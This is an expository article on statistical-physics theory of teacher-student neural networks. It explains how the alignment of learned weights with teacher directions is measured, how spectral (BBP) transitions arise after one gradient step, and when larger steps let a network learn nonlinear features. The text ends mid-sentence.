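# Alignment between learned weights and teacher directions in high-dimensional teacher-student networks

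## What is alignment with a teacher's direction, and how is it measured?

A teacher-student model is a controlled setting for studying how neural networks learn. A researcher chooses a fixed function, the teacher, and uses it to label random inputs. A network, the student, then trains on the labelled inputs. Because the researcher knows the teacher's weights, they can measure how far the student's weights have turned towards the directions in input space that the teacher uses. This is much harder to define for a network trained on photographs, which has no known teacher. Alignment is how closely the student's weights match the teacher's in direction.

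Much of the theory comes from statistical physics. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, traces it to Elizabeth Gardner's calculations for the perceptron, a network with a single neuron. Early work found abrupt jumps to perfect generalisation at particular amounts of data, whereas the worst-case bounds then standard in computer science gave only smooth improvement. Researchers have since aimed to predict typical performance exactly, including the constants.

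### The set-up

Each input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. This distribution is the same in every direction, so if the student's weights come to align with a particular direction, the labels must be the cause. The teacher's output depends on x through one direction or a few. A single-index teacher uses one unit vector u and gives the label y = g(u·x), perhaps plus noise, where u·x is the inner product and the link function g is a function of one variable. A multi-index teacher uses k directions, y = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x), with k fixed and small while d may be in the thousands. The vectors u₁, …, u_k are the target directions.

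In *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, Bruna and Hsu (2025) call the span of these directions the index space and treat it as the target for recovery. The individual vectors are generally not unique, because rotating them within the space and changing g to match gives exactly the same labels.

The student is usually a two-layer network, f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x). Each of its N neurons has a weight vector wᵢ of length d and an output weight aᵢ, and σ is the activation function. The student trains on n samples. Two ratios matter throughout: the sample ratio δ = n/d and the width ratio ψ = N/d.

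### Overlap, and how much of it is luck

The basic measure of alignment is the overlap R, the cosine of the angle between a learned weight vector and a target direction. It equals the inner product of the two vectors when both are scaled to length one. An overlap of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

An untrained neuron has some overlap with u by chance. If u is one of d perpendicular axes, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with all d axes add up to 1. For a random vector, these squared overlaps all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1000. The probability of a larger overlap falls quickly with its size, and for d = 1000 the probability of an overlap above 0.5 is less than 10⁻⁵⁴.

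Any positive overlap that does not shrink toward zero as d grows must therefore come from learning. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, use this to define two levels of recovery. A method achieves weak recovery if its overlap stays above some fixed positive number with probability tending to 1, and strong recovery if the overlap tends to 1. They call the region near R = 0 the equator of the sphere, and in high dimensions nearly every random starting point lies there.

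The overlap expected by chance is higher when one picks the largest of many. Among a thousand random neurons in a thousand dimensions, the largest overlap with a given target direction is roughly 0.1, three times the typical value. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, therefore treat an overlap as a sign of learning only when it exceeds the largest value expected among the same number of random overlaps.

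Similarity between two students does not show that either is aligned with the teacher. Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, describes states of energy-based networks, a different family of models, in which separate learning attempts resemble each other but have close to zero overlap with the teacher.

### What an overlap is worth: the perceptron

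The perceptron gives the overlap a direct practical meaning. Teacher and student both output only a sign, sign(u·x) and sign(w·x). To find how often they disagree, look at the plane that contains u and w, since no other part of x affects either sign. Within that plane x points in a uniformly random direction. The signs differ exactly when x falls in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle φ between u and w, so the disagreement takes up 2φ of the full circle 2π. *On-line learning through simple perceptron with a margin* has this picture, with the wedges drawn as arcs on a circle. The error rate on new inputs is

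error = φ/π = arccos(R)/π.

At R = 0 the student is wrong half the time, no better than chance. The error falls to 33.3% at R = 0.5 and 14.4% at R = 0.9, and is still 4.5% at R = 0.99. Near perfect alignment (R = 1), the error is approximately √(2(1 − R))/π, so halving it requires cutting 1 − R to a quarter of its value.

The formula still serves as a check on newer theory. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) recovers it as the one-dimensional case of an expression for perceptrons with vector outputs. If the teacher receives inputs corrupted by Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each coordinate, the error becomes arccos(R/√(1 + s²))/π (*Non-equilibrium physics*, 2023), which stays above zero even for a perfectly aligned student. With s = 0.5, such a student errs 14.8% of the time.

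A two-layer student has no such one-line conversion, because its error also depends on the output weights and on the overlaps between its neurons. Overlaps with u don't determine the overlaps between neurons, since two neurons that each have overlap 0.7 with u may be identical or may differ in their components orthogonal to u.

### Why the numbers settle

An overlap in a trained network depends on random data and random initial weights, but in high dimension it varies little from run to run, for much the same reason that the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses settles near a half. Suppose training leaves a neuron with the weight vector u + ε, where ε is random noise spread evenly over all d coordinates and has about the same length as u. The noise has almost no component along u, and its squared length barely varies because it is a sum of d small independent terms. The overlap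 is therefore near 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in every run, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 at d = 100 and 0.004 at d = 10,000.

The number of samples n must grow with d for this picture to hold. For the simplest estimator of a single target direction, the average of yx over the samples, Bruna and Hsu find that the squared error relative to the signal is of order d/n, provided the labels have a linear component. Holding δ = n/d fixed therefore keeps signal and noise comparable in size. In the proportional limit, n and d grow without bound at a fixed ratio, and N grows with them where the theory covers wide students. The alignment coefficient is the value to which an overlap, or its square, converges in this limit. Whether a result uses the overlap or its square affects how to read it, since a squared overlap of 0.25 is an overlap of 0.5.

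Mathematicians have proved this kind of convergence for training networks with few neurons, but Zhou and colleagues assume it for wide teachers and students.

### Three regimes of width

The number of overlaps to track depends on N. In a narrow network, N stays fixed while d grows. For example, a student with two neurons and a teacher with two directions have four teacher-student overlaps. These overlaps, together with those among the student's own neurons, describe the learning completely. David Saad and Sara Solla developed this approach in the 1990s.

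Extensive width means that N grows in proportion to d. If the teacher is equally wide, a student with a thousand neurons has a million teacher-student overlaps, so Zhou and colleagues describe the distribution of the overlaps rather than their individual values. Cui regards this regime as a way to study networks with very many parameters without reducing them to a fixed kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

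That reduction can happen when N is much larger than d. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term lazy training for when a model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point while its parameters hardly change. For example, suppose the output is a sum over N neurons divided by √N. If every neuron moves by 1/√N in a helpful direction, the output changes by N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1, which is enough to fit the labels. With 10,000 neurons, each weight vector has moved by a hundredth of its length, and its overlap with any target direction has changed by about 0.01 at most. Dividing the sum by N instead, which is called mean-field scaling, forces each neuron to move by an amount of order one and allows alignment in networks of any width.

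In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) trained two students, one in the mean-field scaling and one in the lazy scaling, on a teacher with two target directions, at d = 512 and δ = ψ = 10. Both reached a training loss below 0.001, but the neurons moved to the target directions only in the mean-field student and stayed near where they began in the lazy one, so a low training loss is not evidence of alignment.

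### Single neurons, singular vectors and subspaces

The obvious measure for one student neuron is the cosine between its weights and a target direction, but that direction must first be chosen. Swapping two student neurons along with their output weights doesn't change the function the network computes, so neurons can't be paired by index. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, assign each student neuron to the teacher neuron with which it overlaps most, and average the mismatch √(1 − R²) over the network, where R is the overlap. Several student neurons may then share one teacher neuron. Zhou and colleagues, whose teacher and student have equal width, look for the one-to-one matching with the largest total overlap. If the activation is even, as z² is, w and −w produce the same output, so only |R| or R² is meaningful.

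Looking at each neuron's cosine separately can miss learning that the neurons share. For example, if d = N = 1000 and each weight vector is a random vector of length about one plus a shift of ±0.063 along u, no single neuron stands out, because the shift is only twice the chance level. But all 1000 shifts lie along the same line, so the leading singular vector of the weight matrix (the input direction along which the weights are jointly largest) has an overlap of 0.87 with u.

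Random matrix theory explains the source of that number. When a large symmetric matrix of random entries is scaled appropriately, its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2 and form what is called the bulk. Adding the matrix θuuᵀ introduces a signal of strength θ along u. *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models* (2024) reviews the classical result that, for θ below 1, the largest eigenvalue stays at 2 and its eigenvector is uncorrelated with u. For θ above 1, a single eigenvalue, called the spike, leaves the bulk and settles at θ + 1/θ, and the squared overlap of its eigenvector with u converges to 1 − 1/θ².

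This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. At θ = 1.1 the spike is at 2.01, barely outside the bulk, and the overlap is already 0.42. At θ = 2 the spike is at 2.5 and the overlap is 0.87. In simulations from *A Cascade of Volterra-Operator BBP Transitions in a Correlated Wigner Matrix* (2026), with matrices of size 2000 and a signal of strength 2.55, the largest eigenvalue was 2.93 ± 0.03, close to the predicted 2.94. The overlap here grows continuously from zero at the threshold, but *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) identifies bulks with differently shaped edges for which the overlap jumps.

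In a weight matrix, the noise is the random initial weights and the signal is what the neurons have learned in common. Singular values replace eigenvalues, and the threshold depends on ψ. For ψ = 1 the two formulas above still hold, and the thousand small shifts together give a signal of strength 0.063 × √1000 = 2. Ba and colleagues measure alignment this way in their formula for one gradient step, which the next section covers.

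Alignment is harder to measure with quadratic activations, because a student can match the teacher's output without its neurons matching the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's two neurons compute x₁² + x₂². A student whose neurons are rotated by 45 degrees computes ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)², which is the same function, yet no overlap is above 0.71. Overlaps can be even smaller with more neurons. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the student's weights are a rotated mixture of the teacher's k weight vectors, the student matches the teacher's quadratic part exactly while individual overlaps remain of order 1/√k. For k = d = 1000, that is about 0.03, the same as in an untrained network.

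*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by projecting each target direction onto the space that the student's weight vectors span. The squared length of the projection is 1 if the direction lies inside that space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it, and rotating the neurons among themselves does not change it. The chance level of this measure depends on the number of neurons N and the dimension d. A hundred random vectors in a thousand dimensions capture about a tenth of the squared length of any direction. Once N reaches d, random vectors span the whole space, so the measure equals 1 before training begins. In the paper, N grows more slowly than d, which keeps the chance level near zero.

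A further adjustment is necessary when the teacher gives all its directions equal weight and the student has fewer neurons than the teacher. The space spanned by the student's weights can then lie entirely inside the space spanned by the teacher's directions without containing any one of those directions. In this case, alignment can be measured by the principal angles between the two spaces, which compare the whole spaces instead of individual directions.

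### How visible the direction is at the start

Whether the labels offer a student near the equator any hint of u depends on the link function. The tool for working this out is the Hermite expansion, which writes g(z) as a sum of the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. For a standard Gaussian z these are uncorrelated with one another. Let αⱼ be the coefficient of the polynomial of degree j, scaled to unit variance. If teacher and student are single neurons with the same g and overlap R, the average product of their outputs is, as Bruna and Hsu show,

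α₀² + α₁²R + α₂²R² + α₃²R³ + …

The expected squared loss over d weights thus depends only on R. The information exponent is the degree of the first non-zero term after the constant. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath defined it as the order of the first non-zero term in the expansion of the expected loss around R = 0. The two definitions agree when the student has the teacher's link function.

The link function z has information exponent 1, z² − 1 has 2, and z³ − 3z has 3. At a chance overlap of 0.03, the correlations between the student's and teacher's outputs are 0.03, 0.0009 and 0.000027 respectively, so a higher exponent means a weaker signal at the start. Small changes to g can change the exponent. For example, plain z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it has a linear part and an exponent of 1. Among common activations, *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) lists ReLU,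 max(0, z), with exponent 1 and |z| with exponent 2.

The information exponent describes the original labels, but a learner can transform them first. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For polynomial link functions, it is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). For example, the cubic labels y = z³ − 3z have no correlation with z, but the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the labels lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.

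## How much alignment does one gradient step produce?

If the teacher's link function has a linear part, the first gradient already has a usable component along the target direction. Ba and colleagues derived a closed formula for how much of that component ends up in the student's weights when width, sample size and input dimension grow in proportion. Most of the formula follows from short calculations.

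Their student is the two-layer network introduced earlier, with the sum over neurons divided by √N. Each weight vector starts as a random Gaussian vector of length about one. Each output weight starts as a Gaussian number of size about 1/√N, so the list a of all output weights also has length about one. Together with the division by √N, this gives the mean-field scaling. The output weights then stay fixed while every wᵢ takes one gradient step on the squared error over all n samples. The learning rate η does not grow with the network. (Their update includes a factor √N, which cancels the 1/√N in front of the student.)

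### All the neurons move along one line

Differentiating the loss gives the change in the weights of neuron i:

Δwᵢ = η aᵢ × the average over the samples of (y − f(x)) σ′(wᵢ·x) x.

Two approximations simplify this. At the start f(x) is only about 1/√N in size, because the random output weights nearly cancel one another, so y − f(x) is close to y. And since wᵢ·x is roughly a standard Gaussian number z, the slope σ′(wᵢ·x) fluctuates around the average μ₁ = E[σ′(z)]. For a Gaussian z this average equals E[zσ(z)], the linear coefficient in the activation's Hermite expansion. It is 1 for σ(z) = z and about 0.61 for tanh. With the slope replaced by its average, the change becomes

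Δwᵢ ≈ ημ₁aᵢv, where v = Xᵀy/n.

Here X is the matrix with the n inputs as its rows and y is the list of labels, so v is just the average of yx over the samples. The only thing that still depends on the neuron is the number aᵢ. Every neuron moves along the same line, forwards if its output weight is positive and backwards if it is negative. If W₀ and W₁ are the weight matrices before and after the step, with one column per neuron, then

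W₁ ≈ W₀ + ημ₁vaᵀ.

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

Summed over all the weights, the part of the gradient that the second approximation discards can be as large as the part it keeps. But the discarded part differs from neuron to neuron, so it spreads over very many directions and contributes little to any one of them. Ba and colleagues measure the error by the operator norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any single direction, and prove that the relative error is at most a constant times (log n)²/√n. This bound tends to zero slowly, and at n = 8,000 it is still about 0.9 times the unknown constant. The theorem alone therefore does not guarantee a good approximation at that size, and simulations are needed to check it.

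### How well that line points at the teacher

Bruna and Hsu analyse v as a simple estimator of the target direction u. Its average is μ₁*u, where μ₁* = E[zg(z)] is the linear coefficient of the teacher's link function g. With finitely many samples, v also has a random component, and we can determine its size from the squared length of v.

Expanding |v|² gives n² products, one for each pair of samples, all divided by n². A pair of different samples contributes μ₁*² on average. A sample paired with itself contributes y²|x|², which is close to y²d, and there are n such terms. So

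|v|² → μ₁*² + μ̄²/δ,

where μ̄² = E[g(z)²] is the mean square of the teacher's output. The component of v along u tends to μ₁*. Dividing its square by |v|² gives the squared cosine of the angle between v and u, which one can call the sampling factor:

sampling factor = μ₁*² / (μ₁*² + μ̄²/δ).

For a linear teacher, g(z) = z, the sampling factor is δ/(δ + 1), or 0.5 at δ = 1 and 0.8 at δ = 4. A ReLU teacher has μ₁* = ½ and μ̄² = ½, which gives δ/(δ + 2), or 0.67 at δ = 4. The teacher's nonlinear part enters μ̄² but not μ₁*. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) describes this part as effectively noise that v cannot learn. A constant offset also enters only μ̄², so subtracting the mean from the ReLU labels lowers μ̄² from 0.50 to 0.34 and raises the sampling factor at δ = 4 from 0.67 to 0.75 without more data.

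This formula should also include label noise, which the theorem of Ba and colleagues, as printed, omits. They allow noisy labels but define μ̄ as the norm of the teacher function alone. A sample paired with itself contributes the square of its noisy label, so noise of variance ν must turn μ̄² into μ̄² + ν. The noise variance appears in the intermediate steps of their own proof, and the corresponding limits in Moniri and Hassani contain the mean square of the full noisy label. The omission matters when noise is strong. With ν = 1, a linear teacher and δ = 4, the sampling factor is 0.67 with the noise term and 0.80 without it.

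If the teacher has several target directions, v is still a single direction. Its average is the sum of the target directions, each weighted by its linear coefficient, so a direction with a linear coefficient of zero contributes nothing. With k perpendicular directions of equal weight, the squared overlap of v with any one of them cannot exceed 1/k, however much data there is. Ba and colleagues state their theorem for this combined direction, called u below.

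### When the shared shift stands out from the random weights

The rank-one matrix ημ₁vaᵀ has to compete with the random matrix W₀. Its strength is the product of the lengths of its factors. Since a has length one, that is θ₁ = ημ₁|v|, or

θ₁² = μ₁²η²(μ₁*² + μ̄²/δ).

The singular values of W₀ form a bulk that ends at 1 + √ψ. Suppose W₁ has a singular value beyond that edge, and call its square λ. Let h(λ) be the average of x/(λ − x) over all eigenvalues x of W₀ᵀW₀. In the limit, the equation that Ba and colleagues derive for λ is equivalent to θ₁²h(λ) = 1. Far from the bulk h is close to zero. It grows as λ comes down towards the bulk, and at the edge it reaches 1/√ψ. The equation therefore has a solution only if θ₁² is greater than √ψ, that is, if

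θ₁ > ψ^(1/4).

This is the BBP transition for the weight matrix after one step. Above the threshold one singular value leaves the bulk and settles at √((1 + θ₁²)(ψ + θ₁²))/θ₁. The squared overlap between its singular vector and v converges to a second factor, the spectral factor:

spectral factor = (θ₁⁴ − ψ) / (θ₁²(θ₁² + 1)).

At ψ = 1 this reduces to 1 − 1/θ₁², the classical formula for symmetric matrices.

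What remains is to get from v to u. The initial weights know nothing about the data and favour no direction. So whatever part of the singular vector is perpendicular to v points in a random direction, and its overlap with u is negligible in high dimension. The two squared cosines therefore multiply:

squared overlap with u → sampling factor × spectral factor,

or zero when θ₁ is at or below the threshold. This is the alignment coefficient of Ba and colleagues, for the square of the overlap. The sampling factor measures how well the data locate the target direction, and the spectral factor measures how clearly the step shows up among the random weights.

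A spike can appear without alignment. If the teacher has no linear part, v is pure noise, but it still has length μ̄/√δ, and a large enough η pushes a singular value out of the bulk. Moniri and Hassani tested this with the cubic teacher z³ − 3z, at d = 14,000, n = 40,000 and N = 20,000, and one singular value left the bulk after the first step. In the limit, the direction the network learned in that step has no overlap with the teacher's.

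### A worked example

With μ₁ = 1, a noiseless linear teacher (μ₁* = μ̄ = 1) and η = 2, we get θ₁² = 4(1 + 1/δ). The last three columns give the squared overlap for three widths.

| δ | θ₁² | Sampling factor | ψ = 2 | ψ = 8 | ψ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0 |
| ∞ | 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

For example, when δ = 4 and ψ = 2, the spectral factor is (25 − 2)/(5 × 6) = 0.77. The squared overlap is therefore 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.61, and the overlap is 0.78. The spike is at 2.90, outside the bulk, which ends at 2.41.

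The overlap of 0.78 is for the direction that the shifts have in common, as in the earlier example of a thousand shifted neurons. With d = 2,000 and N = 4,000, the step moves a typical neuron only about 0.03 along u.

A larger learning rate η affects only the spectral factor, which it always raises. At δ = 4 and ψ = 2, the squared overlap is 0 for η = 1, 0.61 for η = 2 and 0.76 for η = 4. As η grows further, the squared overlap approaches the sampling factor of 0.80 but does not exceed it, because a longer step along v cannot correct the direction of v.

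Across the table, the squared overlap falls as the student gets wider. The sum of the squares of all the neurons' weights along an input direction measures how strongly the weights respond to that direction. For random weights this sum is ψ on average, but it varies between directions. At ψ = 25 it runs from 16 to 36, and for any ψ ≥ 1 the range is 4√ψ wide. The gradient step adds θ₁² to the sum along v regardless of the number of neurons, because doubling N halves the squared shift of each one. Widening the student therefore increases the random variation without increasing the signal. The signal stands out once it exceeds √ψ, a quarter of the range, so a student sixteen times as wide needs twice the learning rate to cross the threshold.

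This result applies to a fixed η. At ψ = 25 and δ = 4, doubling η from 2 to 4 raises the squared overlap from 0 to 0.71, so a wide student can align in one step with a larger η.

More data turns v towards u, which raises the sampling factor. It also removes noise from v, which makes v shorter. This lowers θ₁ and therefore the spectral factor. At ψ = 2, the first effect is larger at every sample size, so the squared overlap keeps rising. At ψ = 8, the squared overlap peaks near δ = 3.3 and then declines. At ψ = 25, it is 0.27 for a student with as many samples as input dimensions, but zero for one with unlimited data, because the cleaner gradient is too short to escape the bulk.

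Ba and colleagues remark that the squared overlap never exceeds its value at infinite δ, but at ψ = 8 their own formula gives 0.45 for δ = 4 and 0.40 for infinite δ. The remark holds when θ₁ is well above the threshold. Near the threshold, even label noise can help, because it lengthens the step. At δ = 4 and ψ = 25, noise of variance 1 raises the squared overlap from 0 to 0.17. These effects are not a reason to prefer bad data, since with unlimited data a larger η brings the squared overlap arbitrarily close to 1. However, an experiment that varies n at a fixed learning rate also varies the step length.

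### How well simulations match

In the paper's most direct test, Ba and colleagues plot the squared overlap of the leading singular vector against the learning rate for several sample sizes, using tanh networks with d = 2,048 and ψ = 2. They report that the simulated points closely match the formula's curves, which is useful evidence because the proven error bound is weak at such sizes. They also conclude from the plot that more samples give greater alignment, but by the formula this can hold only at the larger learning rates. If the teacher is also tanh and has no noise, alignment begins at η = 2.25 for δ = 1 but only at η = 3.24 with unlimited data, so the smaller sample gives better alignment between those values.

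The paper's best-known illustration is harder to use because it conflicts with the theorem at the printed settings. It shows a histogram of the singular values of W₁ with a clear spike, and a plot of the spike's singular vector following the teacher's. The settings are a tanh student, a ReLU teacher, η = 2, δ = 4, ψ = 2 and label noise of standard deviation 0.2. With μ₁ = 0.61, μ₁* = 0.5 and μ̄² = 0.5, these give θ₁ ≈ 0.74, or 0.75 with the noise included. Both values are below the threshold of 1.19 at ψ = 2, so the theorem predicts no spike and no alignment. A spike would need η above about 3.2.

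One possible explanation is that the simulation used rescaled functions, but this is a guess, since the caption doesn't mention rescaling. If both tanh and ReLU are shifted and scaled to mean zero and variance one, θ₁ is about 1.9 and the predicted squared overlap is about 0.5. The histogram shows the predicted pattern of an unchanged bulk plus one outlier, but it isn't a numerical check of the formula at the printed settings.

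Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) also found an unchanged bulk in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*. The singular values of the weights stayed the same when gradient descent ran at a small constant learning rate. Other ways of training the same kind of network produced spikes or heavy tails in the spectrum, and similar patterns appeared in conventional networks on real data.

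A spike in the weights matters for prediction only if it reaches the outputs of the hidden neurons. Ba and colleagues found in simulations that, after one step, the leading principal component of the hidden outputs on fresh inputs correlates with their labels. They conjectured a formula for odd activations (those with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh). Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, later worked out the spike in the hidden outputs and its alignment with the test labels. Their analysis requires μ₁ to be non-zero. When μ₁ = 0, a spike of bounded size in the weights does not reach the hidden outputs.

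### What the alignment buys

To measure the benefit of the step, Ba and colleagues freeze the first layer afterward and fit new output weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They use n fresh samples so that the data are independent of the trained weights. The baseline is the same regression on the untrained first layer, known as a random features model. For an odd activation and a single-index teacher with mean zero, they prove that the step lowers the error on new inputs by an amount that converges to a computable limit. The limit is positive whenever μ₁, μ₁* and η are all non-zero, at any sample ratio and width ratio.

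The comparison slightly favours the trained student, which uses 2n labels while the baseline uses n. But extra labels can't be the whole explanation, because the gain persists as δ goes to infinity, where doubling the data makes no difference, and in that limit it increases with η. In simulations at d = 512, averaged over 50 runs, the measured errors matched the predicted ones. The gain shrank as the student got wider, and the theory predicts that it vanishes as ψ goes to infinity. A very wide random layer already preserves the linear information in its input, so there is less to improve.

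The gain also appears below the BBP threshold. In one of these experiments, with a tanh student, a ReLU teacher, δ = 5 and η = 1, 2 or 4, the smallest learning rate gives θ₁ of about 0.35. That is too small for the leading singular vector to align at any of the widths tested, yet the theorem guarantees a lower error. This is because the step strengthens the weights along u by (ημ₁μ₁*)² even when some random direction remains stronger. In the worked example at ψ = 25, the sum of squared weights along u rises from 25 to 29, while the strongest random directions are at 36. The leading singular vector does not reflect this increase, but a regression on all the neurons can use it. The network can therefore learn from the step even when the leading vector has zero overlap.

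With one gradient step at a constant learning rate, the trained student never does better than the best linear predictor, the linear function of x with the smallest expected error, no matter how much data or width it has. This predictor captures μ₁*(u·x) but misses the whole nonlinear part of the teacher, which makes up 7% of the variance of the noiseless labels for a tanh teacher and 27% for ReLU. The same limit applies to random features, to the kernel of the lazy regime and to a broad class of other fixed kernels when n is proportional to d.

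The reason is a property called Gaussian equivalence. Split the output of each hidden neuron into a linear part and a remainder:

σ(wᵢ·x) = μ₁(wᵢ·x) + remainder.

Gaussian equivalence means that, in the proportional limit, replacing every remainder with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance does not change the error of ridge regression. The student's output is then a linear function of x plus noise independent of x, so it cannot represent a nonlinear function of x.

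The remainders act only as noise, even though they are deterministic nonlinear functions of x, and the Hermite expansion roughly explains why. A neuron with overlap R has a correlation of order R with the teacher's linear part and of order R² or smaller with its nonlinear part. Chance overlaps are about 1/√d. A group of nearly perpendicular neurons can explain a share of the teacher's output roughly equal to the sum of their squared correlations. For N neurons with chance overlaps, this sum is about N/d for the linear part, which is of order one, and at most of order N/d² for the nonlinear part, which vanishes as d grows.

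Earlier proofs of Gaussian equivalence covered random first-layer weights. Ba and colleagues extend it to weights after one gradient step, or any fixed number of steps, at a constant learning rate. The extension works because each neuron shifts by only about 1/√N, so its overlap with u stays on the order of chance and different neurons remain nearly perpendicular. The leading singular vector can still have a squared overlap of 0.61. This shared direction makes the linear part of the teacher easier to learn, but a nonlinear fit requires individual neurons with overlaps above 1/√d. That can happen when the learning rate grows with the size of the network. For this case, *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) proves that the student can learn nonlinear components of the teacher in a single step.

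## What do larger, further and repeated steps add?

After one gradient step at a constant learning rate, each neuron has moved only about 1/√N, and the student cannot beat the best linear predictor. A larger step can change this. Suppose the learning rate grows with the width as η = N^α (the exponent α is unrelated to the Hermite coefficients αⱼ). Each neuron then moves by about N^(α − 1/2). For N = 10,000, that is 0.01 at α = 0, 0.1 at α = 1/4, and 1 at α = 1/2, the length of the initial weight vector. Ba and colleagues give reasons for studying exponents from 0 to 1/2. Below 0, the step leaves the prediction error unchanged in the limit. Above 1/2, it overwhelms the initial weights, and the inputs to the neurons grow without bound.

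### A longer first step

The rough count behind Gaussian equivalence also predicts when the equivalence fails. A neuron with overlap R has a correlation of order R^ℓ with the degree-ℓ part of the teacher, so the share of that part N such neurons can together explain is about N × R^(2ℓ). With R = N^(α − 1/2), this share stops vanishing once α reaches (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ). This threshold is 0 for the linear part, 1/4 for the quadratic part, 1/3 for the cubic part and 3/8 for the quartic part, and it approaches 1/2 as the degree rises.

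*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* proves that these are the right thresholds. The proof uses the matrix of hidden outputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The gradient step shifts the neurons' weights along a shared direction v, the average of yx, and expanding the activation in powers of this shift gives a series of rank-one matrices. For input x and neuron i, the entry of the term of power ℓ is a constant times (v·x)^ℓ aᵢ^ℓ. When α lies strictly between (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ) and ℓ/(2ℓ + 2), the first ℓ terms outgrow the bulk and the matrix of hidden outputs gains ℓ spikes. The weight matrix still gains only one spike, because v is the only direction the student has learned. The extra spikes in the hidden outputs correspond to nonlinear functions of the same projection v·x.

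For α above 0 the spectral factor tends to 1, so the squared overlap of the leading singular vector with the target direction u reaches the sampling factor and stays there. What changes as α rises further is how much the output layer can do with the direction. For α between 0 and 1/4, the step lowers the test error by

μ₁*² × (sampling factor) × Γ₁,

and between 1/4 and 1/3 by a further

(quadratic coefficient of the teacher)² × (sampling factor)² × Γ₂,

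where Γ₁ and Γ₂ do not depend on the teacher. The sampling factor enters squared in the second formula because two directions with overlap R have quadratic parts with correlation R². Both reductions are zero if the teacher has no linear part.

The limiting error is constant within each range of α, so it falls in a staircase as the step size grows. The paper tests this with two teachers that have the same linear part and the same label variance: z plus noise of variance 1, and z + (z² − 1)/√2 without noise. With d = 300, n = 1,000 and N = 500, the errors fell for both teachers up to α = 1/4 and separated between 1/4 and 1/3, where the student begins to learn the quadratic part. This agrees with the theory, but at n = 1,000 the whole quadratic range runs only from η = 5.6 to η = 10, and the paper warns of slow convergence.

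### One step that beats fixed kernels

At α = 1/2 all the powers matter at once, and a finite list of spikes no longer describes the hidden outputs. Ba and colleagues therefore bound the error instead of calculating it. Take an input whose projection on u is κ, and a neuron with a shift of length r along u. The neuron receives rκ + ξ, where ξ is the Gaussian contribution of its random initial weights. Averaging over many such neurons removes the randomness and leaves a smoothed activation, E[σ(rκ + ξ)], as a function of κ. Let τ be the mean squared difference between this curve and the teacher's link function at the best r. For large enough δ, the error after one step is at most

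10τ + C(√(τ/δ) + 1/δ),

with C a constant.

For example, suppose the student and teacher both use erf, an S-shaped function. Smoothing stretches the curve by a factor √3, and a shift of length r = √3 undoes the stretch, so τ is zero. The error then falls at least as fast as 1/δ. The fixed kernels that cannot beat a linear predictor have an error at least as large as the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part, however large δ is. One long step therefore beats all of them when δ is large enough, and Ba and colleagues prove the same for a tanh student with a tanh teacher. The bound implies an advantage only when the nonlinear variance exceeds 10τ, so the guarantee depends on how well the student and teacher functions match.

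### The exact error of a simplified network

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Feature Learning in Two-layer Networks after One Gradient-step*, replace the bound with an exact error for a simplified model of the trained network. Their student has an odd activation and equal initial output weights, so every neuron takes a step of the same length. They model its weights as spiked random features: each weight vector is a random vector of squared length c plus a common shift of length r along one direction, the spike, whose overlap with u is γ. Write the learning rate as η = t√N in the scaling of Ba and colleagues, and let δ₀ be the sample ratio for the gradient step. The squared overlap γ² is then the sampling factor at δ₀, and the other two parameters are

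r = tμ₁√(μ₁*² + μ̄²/δ₀), c = 1 + t² Var(σ′) μ̄²/δ₀.

The second term in c comes from the part of the gradient that differs between neurons. This part is negligible after a short step but now lengthens the random part of the weights.

One of their experiments uses tanh for both student and teacher, with d = N = 2,000, t = 2.5 and δ₀ = 2.5. The formulas give r = 1.10, γ = 0.84 and c = 1.10. Each neuron therefore has an overlap of about 0.84 × 1.10/√(1.10 + 1.10²) = 0.61 with u, compared with a chance level of 0.02. After a step at a constant learning rate, only the shared singular vector could have an overlap this large. The network's learned function along u was a straight line without the step and a close approximation of tanh with it.

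The error calculation uses a conditional form of Gaussian equivalence. Let κ now be the input's projection on the spike. Once κ is fixed, the output of a neuron with random weights w behaves like

A(κ) + B(κ)(w·x) + C(κ) × independent noise,

where A(κ) is the smoothed activation from before, B(κ) is its remaining linear response and C(κ) is the size of what is left over. The student can thus be nonlinear in κ but only linear in the rest of the input. After ridge regression on fresh samples, five summary statistics determine the error:

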